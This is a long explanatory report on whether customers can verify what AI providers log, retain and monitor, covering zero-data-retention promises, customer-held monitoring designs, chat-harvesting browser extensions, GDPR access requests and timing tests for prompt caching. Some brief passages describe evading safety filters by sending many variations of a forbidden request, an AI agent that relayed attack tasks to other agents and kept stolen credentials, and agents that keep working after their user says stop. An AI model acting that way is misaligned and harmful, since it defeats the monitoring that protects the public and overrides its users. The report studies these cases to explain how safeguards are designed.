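# Can anyone verify what an AI inference provider logs and monitors?

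## What an AI provider can record, and who handles a request

An AI inference provider is a company that runs an AI model on its own servers and returns answers to customers' requests. OpenAI and Anthropic run models they built themselves, while Amazon and Microsoft also run models built by other companies. A request usually starts in an app or in a customer's own software and reaches the provider through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. The provider's model processes the customer's text, called the prompt, in a data centre and sends back a reply.

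A model needs the prompt in readable form to respond to it. A messaging service can encrypt a message so that only the sender and the recipient can read it, because the service only has to pass it along. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a 2024 description of the company's own cloud system for AI, rules that method out for inference because the server has to compute on the unencrypted request. Whoever runs the server can therefore record the prompt. Providers promise to delete prompts after a set time or immediately, to keep employees from reading them, and to monitor them with software for signs of misuse. A law firm may depend on the deletion, and a government worried about cyberattacks may depend on the monitoring. Whether either can check these promises depends first on what there is to record and how many companies can record it.

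### Logging, monitoring, retention, review and training

Discussions of AI privacy often conflate five practices that a provider can adopt separately. *Logging* is recording a request's content or circumstances. *Monitoring* is examining requests and answers for misuse or faults, which doesn't require a lasting record. *Retention* is keeping a record after the provider has answered. *Human review* is a person reading some of the content, and *training* is using that content to build or improve a model.

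A provider can monitor every request and store none. Microsoft approves some business customers of its cloud for an arrangement it calls modified abuse monitoring. AI models may still examine these customers' prompts and answers as they pass through, but Microsoft stores none of them for abuse review and no employee reads them. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes a similar arrangement at Amazon's cloud division, where classifiers (programs that assign a type of harm and a level of confidence) may run over inputs and outputs that the service does not store.

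A provider can also store text without using it to improve products or letting employees read it freely. By default, Google keeps the developer logs covered by its *Data logging and sharing* for up to 55 days and does not use the prompts in them to improve its products. For its most capable models, Anthropic requires even business customers with strict privacy terms to accept 30 days of retention. But under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read the stored text by default. Approved reviewers get access through a controlled process, for instance after software has flagged something, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

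These gaps make it easy to mistake one promise for another. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that a company that promises not to train on customers' data may still keep it, and that a company whose employees cannot see a prompt may still run software that can read it.

The strictest promise in common use is zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) defines it as not retaining prompts or responses after processing a request, except for images that OpenAI's software flags as possible child sexual abuse material. ZDR applies to content, so a provider can still keep other records of a request. For example, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers under its ZDR agreements. Each result is a safety signal, a short label that names a type of possible misuse but does not include the text that triggered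 it.

### The path of one request

Software that runs an AI model can leave copies of a prompt in several places, even on the user's own computer. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, studied software that runs models entirely on a personal computer, with no provider involved. A prompt passes through parsers, a template that formats it for the model, working memory and the application's own storage, and each component handles copying and retention separately. The researchers recovered prompts from memory after the model had answered, and found that the surrounding applications could write prompts to disk as plain text. They did not test a provider's servers, but those presumably have the same kinds of components and many more.

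The next party to handle a request is the company that makes the app. Cursor, which sells a widely used AI code editor, lists its suppliers in *安全*, the Chinese version of its security page. Ten outside companies run systems that receive customers' code, though no single request goes through all of them. Cloudflare passes traffic through, Amazon hosts the main servers, and several others run models. Even when customers enter the key from their own OpenAI account, their requests go through Cursor's servers before reaching OpenAI, because Cursor assembles the final prompt there. The editor also sends requests at each keystroke to suggest the next few words, even if the programmer hasn't asked for anything.

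Cursor says it keeps its promise to users who turn on privacy mode by running two nearly identical copies of each service. In the privacy copy, the logging functions do nothing unless a programmer has used a specially named variant. The promise therefore depends on a few lines of code and on the people who review changes to them. Willison (2025) calls supplier lists like Cursor's a loose "view source" for a company's infrastructure, after the browser command that displays a web page's code. These lists show which suppliers could record a request, but not what each one does record.

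Users can often choose who handles a request, and therefore who can record it. For Zed, another code editor, *AI Privacy* lists the options: a model that Zed arranges, the user's own account with a provider, a gateway with further providers behind it, or a server on the user's own machine. In most of these cases, terms other than Zed's apply to the prompt.

A gateway, or router, is a company that takes a request and forwards it to one of many providers. OpenRouter stores metadata for every request, such as its length and the delay before the answer. It does not store the text unless the customer opts in, its screening flags possible child abuse material, or the request uses one of certain models whose terms require retention for safety. It also has a model sort a small sample of prompts into categories, and stores the categories without the customer's identity. OpenRouter says customers cannot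 have the activity logs deleted. Each provider follows its own policy. OpenRouter sorts providers into those with no routine storage, those that may store any data but only to prevent abuse, and the rest. It takes the retention policies from the providers' own terms.

Big cloud companies also resell models, so who holds the prompt depends on which service the customer uses. Anthropic's Claude is the clearest case. Anthropic's *API and data retention* names Anthropic as the data processor, the company that handles the content on the customer's behalf, for requests through its own API and Microsoft's Foundry service. Amazon is the processor for requests through its Bedrock service. An answer on Microsoft's support site explains that in Foundry, Microsoft manages identity and billing while Anthropic processes the prompts. On Bedrock, Amazon stores all traffic to some Claude models and only flagged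 traffic to most OpenAI models. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon does not share the stored traffic with the company that made the model.

When a request reaches the provider, a server decrypts the connection. This server may belong to another firm. OpenAI, for example, has Cloudflare decrypt connections to its American and European regional addresses. From then on, the machines that handle the request can read its text. Apple's engineers describe this as a weak point because a load balancer (a machine that spreads requests over many servers) could log thousands of requests while someone is troubleshooting it.

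Safety filters run next, some before the model and some on its answer. The provider can discard each filter's verdict, keep only the verdict, or keep it with the text. OpenAI's default abuse-monitoring logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier results. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* allows the company to keep flagged prompts and answers for up to two years, and their classification scores for up to seven.

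The model stores nothing between requests, but the server running it may. Providers cache the numbers that the model computes from a piece of text so that they can reuse them when other requests begin with the same text. OpenAI may keep these numbers, encrypted, for up to 24 hours on the machine that ran the model. Anthropic holds its version in memory, along with cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints of the text), and deletes both soon after the cache expires. Both companies permit this caching under zero data retention (ZDR). Other features need more storage. For example, if a customer's software asks OpenAI to work on a long task in the background, OpenAI keeps the response on disk for about ten minutes so that the software can collect it.

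The remaining records are in billing, usage statistics, support tickets and backups. Most of this is metadata, and promises about prompts seldom cover it. In November 2025 an attacker copied data from Mixpanel, a firm that analysed visits to OpenAI's developer website. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the data may have included names, email addresses, rough locations, browsers and account identifiers. It did not include prompts. Keeping every promise about prompts would not have prevented this leak of customer records, which came from a company that handled none of those customers' requests. Backups can also retain deleted data. Cursor deletes an account's data immediately, but copies can remain in backups for up to 30 days.

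### Why "we keep nothing" is the harder claim

A provider can prove that it kept a prompt by producing a copy. Proving that it kept nothing is harder, because it must show that no disk, cache, log file, backup or supplier's database on the prompt's path holds a copy. Finding one empty folder doesn't rule out copies elsewhere, and a single prompt in a forgotten backup would disprove the claim.

Ibrahim and colleagues searched under nearly ideal conditions. They owned the machine, put a unique random marker in each prompt, and looked for that marker in memory and in files. A match proved that a copy of that request had survived. Cleaning routines wiped most, but not all, of the leftover text from memory. Finding no match would have told them only about the places they searched, and a cloud provider's customer cannot search even those.

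An outsider also has no full list of *L*, and the list changes. Apple's engineers give examples of how a provider could accidentally break a no-logging promise. A new software version might add routine logging that captures user data, or an administrator might copy prompts while saving data from a failing server. An inspection that finds no logging of user data therefore proves little about what the provider will log later. Apple's remedy uses trusted execution environments, which are parts of a processor meant to keep data secret even from whoever runs the machine. It also uses attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement about the software it has loaded.

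Exceptions also make it harder to show that a provider broke its promise. Anthropic's ZDR agreements allow storage where the company needs it to comply with the law or combat misuse. Finding a stored prompt disproves "we keep nothing", but showing a breach of the agreement also requires showing that no exception applied, and the provider holds the facts about that. Even an ordinary promise to keep prompts for 30 days is hard to verify in full. A provider can prove that it keeps prompts by producing a record from last week, but proving deletion on day 31 requires showing that no copy remains anywhere.

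### Who checks, and what they are afraid of

Of the three kinds of checker in the evidence, users have the least access to the provider's servers. *Ask in the Crowd* (2026), a paper on private inference, describes users as usually sending prompts verbatim to a cloud model without any view of what happens inside. They see replies, bills, published policies and settings. Microsoft shows customers with modified abuse monitoring a line in their account details that reads "ContentLogging: false". This can help them catch a missed setting, but it is still Microsoft's own statement about its systems. A customer's view of stored data can also be misleading. AWS warns in *Data retention* that even with one common storage setting switched off, some models may retain data for safety review in a form the customer cannot retrieve.

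A company can invite an auditor, who can ask for documents and evidence that customers never see. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists several standards that involve such audits, including SOC 2, under which an independent accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls. The company's management decides what the audit covers. Apple (2026), for example, published a report based on management's assertions about one named system, which provisions its Private Cloud Compute servers, for the year ending in April 2026.

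Governments can use courts and regulators to compel providers to keep or hand over records. In The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including ones that users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect its zero-data-retention (ZDR) customers, because it had never had their data. A court can demand existing records and forbid their destruction, but the claim that the ZDR records never existed came first from OpenAI itself.

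These checkers have opposite worries. Customers mostly worry about *secret logging*, where a provider keeps data it promised not to keep, or a supplier copies data it promised not to copy. People who rely on providers to catch misuse worry about *missing logging*. Anthropic defends its 30-day rule on that ground. In one technique, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. A filter that checks each request separately and keeps no record of it may never detect the series. Microsoft concedes that detection may be less accurate when it does no human review.

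Measures that ease one concern tend to worsen the other. After Anthropic's rule took effect in June 2026, many businesses declined to use the model it covered. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, refused to run its verified tests on that model because doing so would expose its private questions. OpenAI has proposed a compromise in which software looks for patterns across related requests and staff receive only a safety signal.

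Checking that a provider logs everything it claims to log is no easier than checking that it logs nothing in secret. A single unmonitored request would disprove the claim "we monitor every request", but no sample of monitored requests can prove it. "We keep nothing" is similarly hard to prove because it is a claim about all copies. A programmer who asks about a bug may get the same answer whether the provider examined the question, stored it for years or did neither.

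## Breaking a provider's promise into claims that can be checked

"Zero data retention" (ZDR) covers several claims, some much easier to check than others. In 2026 a group of large American banks had to separate those claims before using Anthropic's most capable models. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose members include the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs and Citi, spent months doing so with the company. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, Scott DePasquale, the centre's president, says they settled "who holds the data, who holds the keys", what automated review can see, and when a person may look. A checker also needs to know which data and products the promise covers, how long any copy lasts, and what the exceptions are.

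### What the promise covers, and for how long

Zero data retention (ZDR) covers only some products. OpenAI offers it to eligible API customers, and The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that it never applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans. Even within the API, some features have to store data. Arkolith's *OpenAI Keeps Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models* lists stored conversations, uploaded files, batch jobs and videos among them, and adds that any data a request sends to an outside service falls under that service's policy. Anthropic limits its ZDR agreements to its API and to products that use a business's API key, such as its programming tool Claude Code. These agreements exclude beta products.

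A business can have ZDR for some requests and not others. Under the rule that began in June 2026, a business that wanted to use Anthropic's most capable models had to turn on retention for the workspace (a separately configured part of its account) that used them, but its other workspaces could keep ZDR. On Microsoft's cloud, it needed a separate subscription. An employee who asked whether the company had ZDR could therefore get a truthful "yes" even if ZDR didn't cover the request they were about to send.

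The wording of a time limit also determines what would contradict it. Anthropic promises on one page to delete the retained text automatically after 30 days, with exceptions. Its *Covered Models*, which lists the models under the rule, gives the period as "at least 30 days", followed by automatic deletion. A copy found on day 40, with no exception that applied, would contradict the first statement but not clearly the second.

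With such details filled in, OpenAI is promising roughly that once it has answered a request this customer sent to this part of the API, it keeps none of the text, and it keeps images only if its software flags them as possible child sexual abuse material. That is narrower than "we keep nothing", but a checker would know what to look for.

### The dispute over Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for two new models. Claude Mythos 5 was open only to approved partners. Claude Fable 5, which anyone could buy, was the same underlying model with extra safeguards, particularly against misuse in hacking and biology. The rule applied on every platform that offered the models, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Nothing changed for consumers, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. The rule affected only businesses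 that had zero data retention (ZDR).

Besides repeated variations on a forbidden request, Anthropic's case included state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, which software can detect only by comparing many requests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* later added stolen credentials, because a thief using a company's account is hard to spot without a record of how the account is normally used. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. The example comes from Anthropic's September threat report, which is the company's account of its own traffic. It supports the view that a filter needs some memory, but it doesn't settle how long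 the memory should last or whether Anthropic has to hold the text.

Many customers objected to the retention requirement. According to Anthropic, they generally understood its security value but found it hard to use models that came with it, especially in regulated industries. A bank or hospital that lets a new supplier store sensitive data may have to notify all its own customers and change its contracts. Strict rules also govern who may see privileged legal material or reports on drug safety. These objections would still apply even if Anthropic deleted every prompt on time and nobody ever misused one. Willing (2026) attributes the company's later decision to drop the requirement to these objections in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

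OpenAI made its counter-offer on 19 August, saying it would go on offering ZDR and noting that some recent deployments had required customers to let their provider keep sensitive content. But it accepted the reasoning behind Anthropic's rule. Its existing ZDR safeguards checked each interaction separately, and it also wanted to find patterns across related interactions, including cases where an AI agent keeps working after its user has told it to stop. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the company said it needed some context over time to detect such risks. OpenAI was then testing its solution, Private Safety Processing, with early customers. The customer would keep the content, OpenAI's software would scan it for patterns, and OpenAI would receive only a safety signal.

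Anthropic announced a similar design, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September, after consulting more than 100 customers. Under EFS, the monitored text must still be stored, but businesses can keep it in their own cloud accounts instead of having Anthropic hold it. Until EFS was ready, Anthropic would let eligible customers use the Fable models with ordinary ZDR.

A system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it stores some information over time, as Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report on OpenAI's preview. A checker should therefore ask what the system stores and where. In both new designs, "zero retention" means that the customer retains the content and the provider does not.

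### Who stores the content, who scans it and who gets the signal

| Arrangement | Who stores the content | Who runs the detection | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day rule, on Anthropic's own platform | Anthropic | Anthropic's software, with approved staff able to review flagged text | Anthropic |
| Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI under the customer's keys (an option in development) | OpenAI's software | The customer gets the full alert; OpenAI gets its category and severity |
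| EFS, on Anthropic's own platform | The customer, in its cloud account | Anthropic's software | The customer |
| EFS, through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud | The customer, in its cloud account | Amazon or Google | The customer |

The claim in the last row affects which company needs to be checked. Pogorelec reports that for Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed deployments, the cloud company operates the safeguards and all the data stays in its environment. A Bedrock customer worried about secret logging therefore has to ask about Amazon's systems and staff, and would learn little from inspecting Anthropic's offices.

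OpenAI uses its signal to decide whether to act against an account. Its staff don't receive the content even when the software has flagged it. The customer can investigate with its own records and can choose to show OpenAI the relevant text if it appeals. A business about to lose access to a model it depends on may feel some pressure to do so.

In EFS, the software scans a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. When it finds a pattern, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team can load the Safety Case into the system that collects its other alerts. Anthropic has said these flags go directly to the customer. Its September announcement didn't say whether Anthropic also receives a signal, so customers may not be the only recipients.

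Gogia says Anthropic's original rule and OpenAI's preview differ over who keeps the evidence. In his account, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted to keep the alert and leave the customer with the material needed to investigate it. He adds that zero retention moves the work of investigating to the customer. That appealed to the banks, whose reviewers already had clearance to see the material, but a small company without a security team might not welcome it. Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at Gartner, told CBINEWS that such designs may make AI easier to adopt in finance and healthcare, but advised companies to check them against their own legal duties.

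Critics have also objected to EFS's label. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. MindStudio, a software vendor, called the arrangement "zero data custody" with a standing permission to read, and argued that "zero data retention" overstates the separation. That is a fair description of the design on Anthropic's own platform, and Anthropic did not hide it from customers. One bank quoted in the September announcement said, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

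### Exceptions

OpenAI's exception for suspected child sexual abuse material is the most specific. American law requires the company to report such material, so people review the images that its software flags. The exception applies as soon as the software flags an image, so an innocent image flagged by mistake would also stay on OpenAI's systems until someone looked at it.

Anthropic's exceptions are wider. Its ZDR agreements allow storage to "combat misuse" but don't specify which types of file, so Anthropic decides what serves that purpose. Under the 30-day rule, the company keeps text longer if its software has flagged the text or the law requires the company to keep it. Anthropic calls these cases rare but gives no figure. Its general policy lets it keep flagged text far longer, so the 30-day limit may mean little for a flagged prompt. A legal hold, a duty to preserve records for a court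 case or investigation, can also override a deletion date that a provider intended to honour.

The temporary ZDR for Fable models covers a customer's own internal business applications. Anthropic has extended it to some products that other companies build on Claude, but only on terms it agrees with each company, and it can change or withdraw the arrangement. In all cases, its filters still apply and it can enforce its usage rules.

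In EFS, customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are three separate options, and Anthropic's September announcement describes each as opt-in. Two businesses could both truthfully say they use EFS when only one has ruled out human review. Pogorelec describes the November version more simply, writing that neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud company's can review the content. A customer would need to check its own settings and contract to know which description fits its account.

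### "Our staff cannot see it" and "our systems cannot read it"

Both new monitoring designs use software to read prompts that no employee opens, much as an email company's spam filter reads messages. The software has to process the content of twenty requests to decide whether they add up to an attack. When OpenAI or Anthropic promises that no employee can see a prompt, it is making a claim about which people have permission to open what, and who could change those permissions. A claim that the company's systems cannot read the prompt would be false for any system that does this kind of monitoring on readable text.

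Customer-managed keys don't remove the difference. The customer sets the rules for using the key and can withdraw it, and under EFS the customer also controls the audit log of its storage. Anyone who copies the stored data without the key gets only scrambled text, which protects against a thief who steals a disk or a provider's employee who browses the stored files. But the monitoring software needs readable text, so the customer has to let it use the key or supply the decrypted text some other way.

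OpenAI argues that its staff cannot access the content because they have no copy of the customer's keys. This follows only if staff also cannot change or redirect the software that is allowed to decrypt it. The program sends only a category and a severity in its safety signal, but a later version could send more. OpenAI's claim therefore depends on who can release new versions of the program and who would notice a change. Anthropic's promise about automated review depends on the same things, as do Amazon's and Google's promises wherever those companies run the safeguards.

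The keys also come into use only after the provider's servers have read the prompt, which they must do to answer it. According to Anthropic, neither it nor its cloud partners keep copies once the text has moved to the customer's storage. The customer can see what arrived there but not whether anyone kept another copy, and the keys can't protect a copy made before encryption.

OpenAI has begun testing a product that addresses this earlier stage. On 25 November 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a pilot of Private Inference with a small group of customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) says the model handles prompts inside trusted execution environments, which outsiders are meant to be able to check through attestation. Private Inference aims to make it impossible to look at users' data, but it is still an early test version. EFS and Private Safety Processing,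 as their makers have described them so far, restrict what people see while software still reads the data. *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, therefore overstates the change when it describes the two companies' products together as a shift from promising not to look at data to building systems that make looking impossible.

Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of infrastructure, argues in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption and attestation can provide stronger guarantees than policy alone, and that others can audit them, without making human access routine. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the open problems.

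### The evidence each claim needs

| Claim | What would refute it | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The provider keeps no text after answering | A later copy that no exception covers | Proof that the servers run software with no means of storing content |
| The provider deletes text after 30 days | An older copy with no flag or legal hold | Deletion records, plus a search of live storage and backups |
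| The monitored text is in the customer's account | A setting or contract that places it elsewhere | The customer's own storage, compared with its record of requests |
| No second copy remains after the transfer | A copy on the provider's or cloud company's systems | Inspection of the servers that handle the text before and during the transfer |
| The customer controls the keys | A successful reading of stored text after the customer has withdrawn the key | Key settings and a log of each use |
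| No employee can read the text | A record of a person opening it, or a permission that would allow it | Access settings, access logs, and a test of whether staff can get around them |
| The safety signal contains no content | A signal that includes words from a prompt | The signal's published format, and a sample of what the provider actually receives |
| Only listed exceptions lead to storage | A stored prompt with no recorded reason | Counts of stored items by reason, with checks on a sample |
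| Monitoring finds patterns across requests | A known series of misuse that produced no alert | Tests, agreed with the provider, on series whose content the tester knows |

Customers can partly check two of these claims without the provider's help. A business that uses EFS with its own storage and keys can see in its cloud account which requests are stored and who has permission to use the key. It couldn't see this under the 30-day rule on Anthropic's platform, because Anthropic held the text. For anyone checking the claims, this access is the main improvement from the September change. The customer can also look for missing logs by comparing the stored requests with the ones it sent, although a complete store doesn't prove that the software examined everything in it.

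For the other claims, most of the evidence is on the provider's side. For example, a customer can open a Safety Case and confirm that it contains no prompts. To confirm the same of the safety signal that OpenAI receives, someone would have to inspect OpenAI's end or the connection to it.

An access log can't show on its own that nobody read a customer's data. Anthropic keeps a log that its reviewers can't alter and also offers eligible customers audit logs of access to their data. An entry in such a log is good evidence that somebody looked, but an empty log is good evidence that nobody did only if every way of reading the text creates an entry. A customer can't establish that from the log. An auditor could test it and publish the result in an assurance report, if the provider included it in the audit.

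Finding a stored prompt also may not be enough to refute a provider's claim. Suppose a former employee came forward with a stored copy of a prompt that a ZDR customer had sent to Anthropic months earlier. That would disprove "we keep nothing", but Anthropic could reply that its software had flagged the prompt and that the agreement allowed the company to keep it. Someone could test that reply if the company had recorded the date and reason each time it stored an item. Providers could publish totals from such records without revealing any customer's text.

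### What the companies had released by December 2026

In late November, Anthropic opened a public beta of EFS, which lets business customers keep prompts and responses on their own servers (Bonifacic, 23 November 2026, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*). The beta covers Anthropic's own platform, its version on Amazon's cloud, Amazon Bedrock, and Google's cloud. Microsoft's Foundry is due to follow. EFS is free, but customers pay their cloud company to store and move the data. Thirty-day retention remains the default for the six models that Anthropic had placed under the rule by then.

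OpenAI had planned to start rolling out Private Safety Processing in September and to publish a technical white paper on it. At its developer conference on 29 September, it presented the system as part of a wider offer called Private Intelligence, and by November its product page listed ZDR with Private Safety Processing alongside Private Inference. The white paper does not seem to have appeared by early December. The paper matters because the August preview left out the details a checker needs most: where the monitoring software runs, what it keeps between scans, and how OpenAI controls changes to it. Gogia considers the design entirely feasible and says the hard part is verifying it.

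Anthropic offers a technical paper, *Security and Privacy Design of Anthropic Data Retention and Review*, on its Trust Center, where it posts security documents. Anthropic's original notice of the 30-day rule, *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, links to the paper. According to the notice, the paper covers the privacy controls and the threat model for the retained data (the kinds of attack that Anthropic designed its protections against). A customer can use such a paper to turn general assurances into specific claims, for instance about who can approve a human review, but it is still the company's own description. The paper also accompanied a rule under which Anthropic held the text, so customers of EFS need an equivalent account of how text reaches their storage and what happens to it on the way.

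No independent review of either design appears to have been published. The nearest thing is a programme OpenAI announced on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will work inside OpenAI to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. Assessors with that kind of access could find out whether monitoring catches the misuse it is supposed to catch. To find out whether an OpenAI engineer could read a customer's prompt, they would have to examine the keys, the permissions and the release process.

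## What customers and outside researchers can find out by themselves

Customers and independent researchers can run some checks without a provider's permission, starting with the software on their own devices. Customers can't examine OpenAI's keys or release process, though an embedded assessor might.

### What leaves the user's own device

A researcher can record the traffic that leaves a browser and see whose servers it goes to. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) did this for 20 AI chatbots and found that, during ordinary chats, they contacted a total of 47 outside companies. Of the 178 pairings of a chatbot with an outside domain, 73 involved advertising. Only Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai contacted no outside company. The study didn't count domains with the same owner as the chatbot as outside companies, so its results for Gemini and Meta AI don't rule out traffic to Google's and Meta's own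 large advertising businesses.

Analytics data can also pass through the chatbot's own address. The study found that ChatGPT sent some to chatgpt.com, so it looked like any other request to OpenAI. An observer can see that request leave the browser but can't see whether OpenAI's server passes anything on. A recording with no requests to third parties therefore shows only that the browser sent them nothing directly during that session.

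Inspection works much better when the copying happens on the user's machine, because a researcher can read the code that does it. In December 2025 Koi, a security firm that sells software for detecting risky browser extensions, reported that a free extension called Urban VPN Proxy had been collecting its users' conversations with ten AI chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The extension copied every prompt and reply, with timestamps and conversation identifiers, and sent them to Urban VPN's servers, even when the VPN was off. Users could stop this only by uninstalling the extension. Koi found the same code in seven other extension listings from the same publisher in the Chrome and Edge stores. Together the eight had more than 8 million users.

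Most of those users had little chance of noticing. The collection began with version 5.5.0, released on 9 July 2025, and browsers install such updates automatically. Urban VPN disclosed in its privacy policy that it collected AI prompts and replies and passed on prompts for "marketing analytics purposes". But it declared in the Chrome store that it didn't sell users' data to third parties outside approved uses. Seven of the eight listings also carried a "Featured" badge, which Google says it gives only after its staff review an extension.

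Malwarebytes' *Chrome extension slurps up AI chats after users installed it for privacy* (2025) reported on 18 December that the extensions seemed to be gone from Chrome's store but were still available for Edge. Mishcon de Reya's *Malicious Chrome extensions harvest AI conversations from 900K users* (2026) describes other extensions, since removed, that posed as AI productivity tools. Walton's *Chrome Web Store policy updates* (2026) explains that Google tightened its rules from 1 August 2026. An extension may now collect only data that is strictly necessary for its disclosed purpose, and its developer must tell users if its data practices change after installation.

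The AI providers weren't involved in any of this copying. A provider could honour a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement while an extension in an employee's browser copied every conversation, so a leaked prompt doesn't by itself show that the provider kept it. Koi could prove that conversations went to Urban VPN's servers but, like a provider's customers, it couldn't check what happened to the data after that. It relied instead on the privacy policy, which describes sharing browsing data with an affiliated data broker, BiScience.

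### Asking the company for a copy

People in the European Union can also ask a company what data it holds about them. Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the company must say whether it is processing their data and, if so, supply a copy. It must also explain why it has the data, who receives it and, where possible, how long it will keep it. The company usually has one month to respond. If the copy included a chat that the company had promised to delete, it would show that the company had broken its promise, unless an exception applied.

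This right belongs to individuals, so a bank can't use it to check its own ZDR agreement. An employee whose prompts went through the bank's account would normally have to ask the bank, because the provider handles that data on the bank's behalf.

One person who asked OpenAI for their personal data waited 16 months for a copy. On 17 June 2023 they asked for, among other things, all the personal data about them that the company had used for training and the names of everyone it had shared their data with. They found the answer unsatisfactory and complained to the Dutch data protection authority, which passed the case to its Irish counterpart. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), the Irish regulator wrote to OpenAI on 25 September 2024. OpenAI supplied a copy of the data three weeks later.

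The person was still dissatisfied, and OpenAI's next letter explained why it couldn't give a complete answer about training data. The company doesn't link that data to identities or index it by person. It can search for a specific identifier, and it found no instance of this person's email address, but such a search would miss other mentions of them, so OpenAI couldn't rule those out. When the person didn't respond to the regulator's final message, the regulator treated the complaint as settled. The regulator has powers to inspect a company's systems, but OpenAI ran the search for the email address itself.

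Others have had similar trouble. The researcher Lukasz Olejnik wrote that OpenAI's responses to his 2023 requests "seemed, at times, misleading or contradictory", and that he never got a comprehensible account of what it held about him. The privacy group noyb filed a complaint in Austria in April 2024, partly about access. OpenAI answered the access request that June, but noyb's timeline of the case, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, describes the reply as apparently still incomplete. The complaint moved to Ireland, where the queue is long, and was still pending in December 2025. The law firm William Fry reports that the Irish regulator received 16,160 complaints in 2025 and that access requests were the most common subject, at 42%.

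The right may also become narrower. The European Commission has proposed letting companies refuse a request, or charge for it, when someone abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, an official opinion on the proposal supported a clearer definition of abuse but recommended tying it to abusive intention. Checking whether a company has kept one's own chats seems to be data protection under any interpretation, but a researcher who files requests with twenty companies to compare their answers might have more trouble showing that their purpose qualifies. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) reported that the proposal was still before the Council and Parliament in July 2026.

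A company that says it holds no chats may be right, or it may have searched under the wrong identifier or overlooked a backup. The reply still has some value because it commits the company to a specific answer that a regulator could later test.

### Timing a provider's replies

Researchers can also detect one kind of storage, prompt caching, from outside by timing replies. When the opening of a prompt is already in the provider's cache, the first piece of the reply arrives sooner. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used this effect to test 17 providers in September and early October 2024.

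They began by assuming that the provider stored nothing from a prompt that could affect the speed of later replies. If so, replies should be equally fast whether or not someone had already sent the opening of the prompt. Each test timed 250 prompts whose openings they had sent before and 250 new ones, in random order. The prompts were strings of about 5,000 random letters. Two such prompts had less than a 1 in 10²⁵ chance of sharing even their first 15 letters, so a coincidental match couldn't explain a fast reply.

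The researchers then compared the two sets of times with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This looks for the cut-off time at which the two sets differ most:

D = max over *t* of [F_seen(*t*) − F_new(*t*)]

Here F(*t*) is the share of replies that arrived within *t* seconds. The p-value is the chance of getting a gap of at least D if the provider had cached nothing. Gu and colleagues required a p-value below 10⁻⁸, or an even lower one when they ran several versions of a test. With 250 replies in each set, the gap must be at least 27 percentage points to meet the 10⁻⁸ threshold. This strict threshold makes false alarms very unlikely, but the test can miss caching that has a smaller effect.

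To find out who shared a cache, the researchers varied who had sent the earlier prompt: the same user, a colleague in the same organisation, or a user in a different one. A speed-up in the last case meant that one customer's prompts affected how fast another customer got a reply.

In one run, the researchers sent the same prompt 25 times in a row to text-embedding-3-small, an OpenAI model that turns text into a list of numbers that software can use for searching. Nineteen replies took between 0.076 and 0.280 seconds, with a median of just under 0.1. The other six, starting with the tenth reply, took between 0.032 and 0.039 seconds, which is the kind of difference the researchers were looking for. OpenAI was probably spreading requests over several servers with separate caches, so a repeat was fast only if it reached a server that already had the prompt.

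Because of this scattering, an auditor who sent each prompt only once would have wrongly cleared the model. When one user sent each prompt once and a user in another organisation then sent a prompt with the same opening, the test showed no significant difference (p = 0.41, timed from the researchers' computer). When the first user sent each prompt 25 times, the p-value fell to 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹, which corresponds to a gap of about 41 percentage points.

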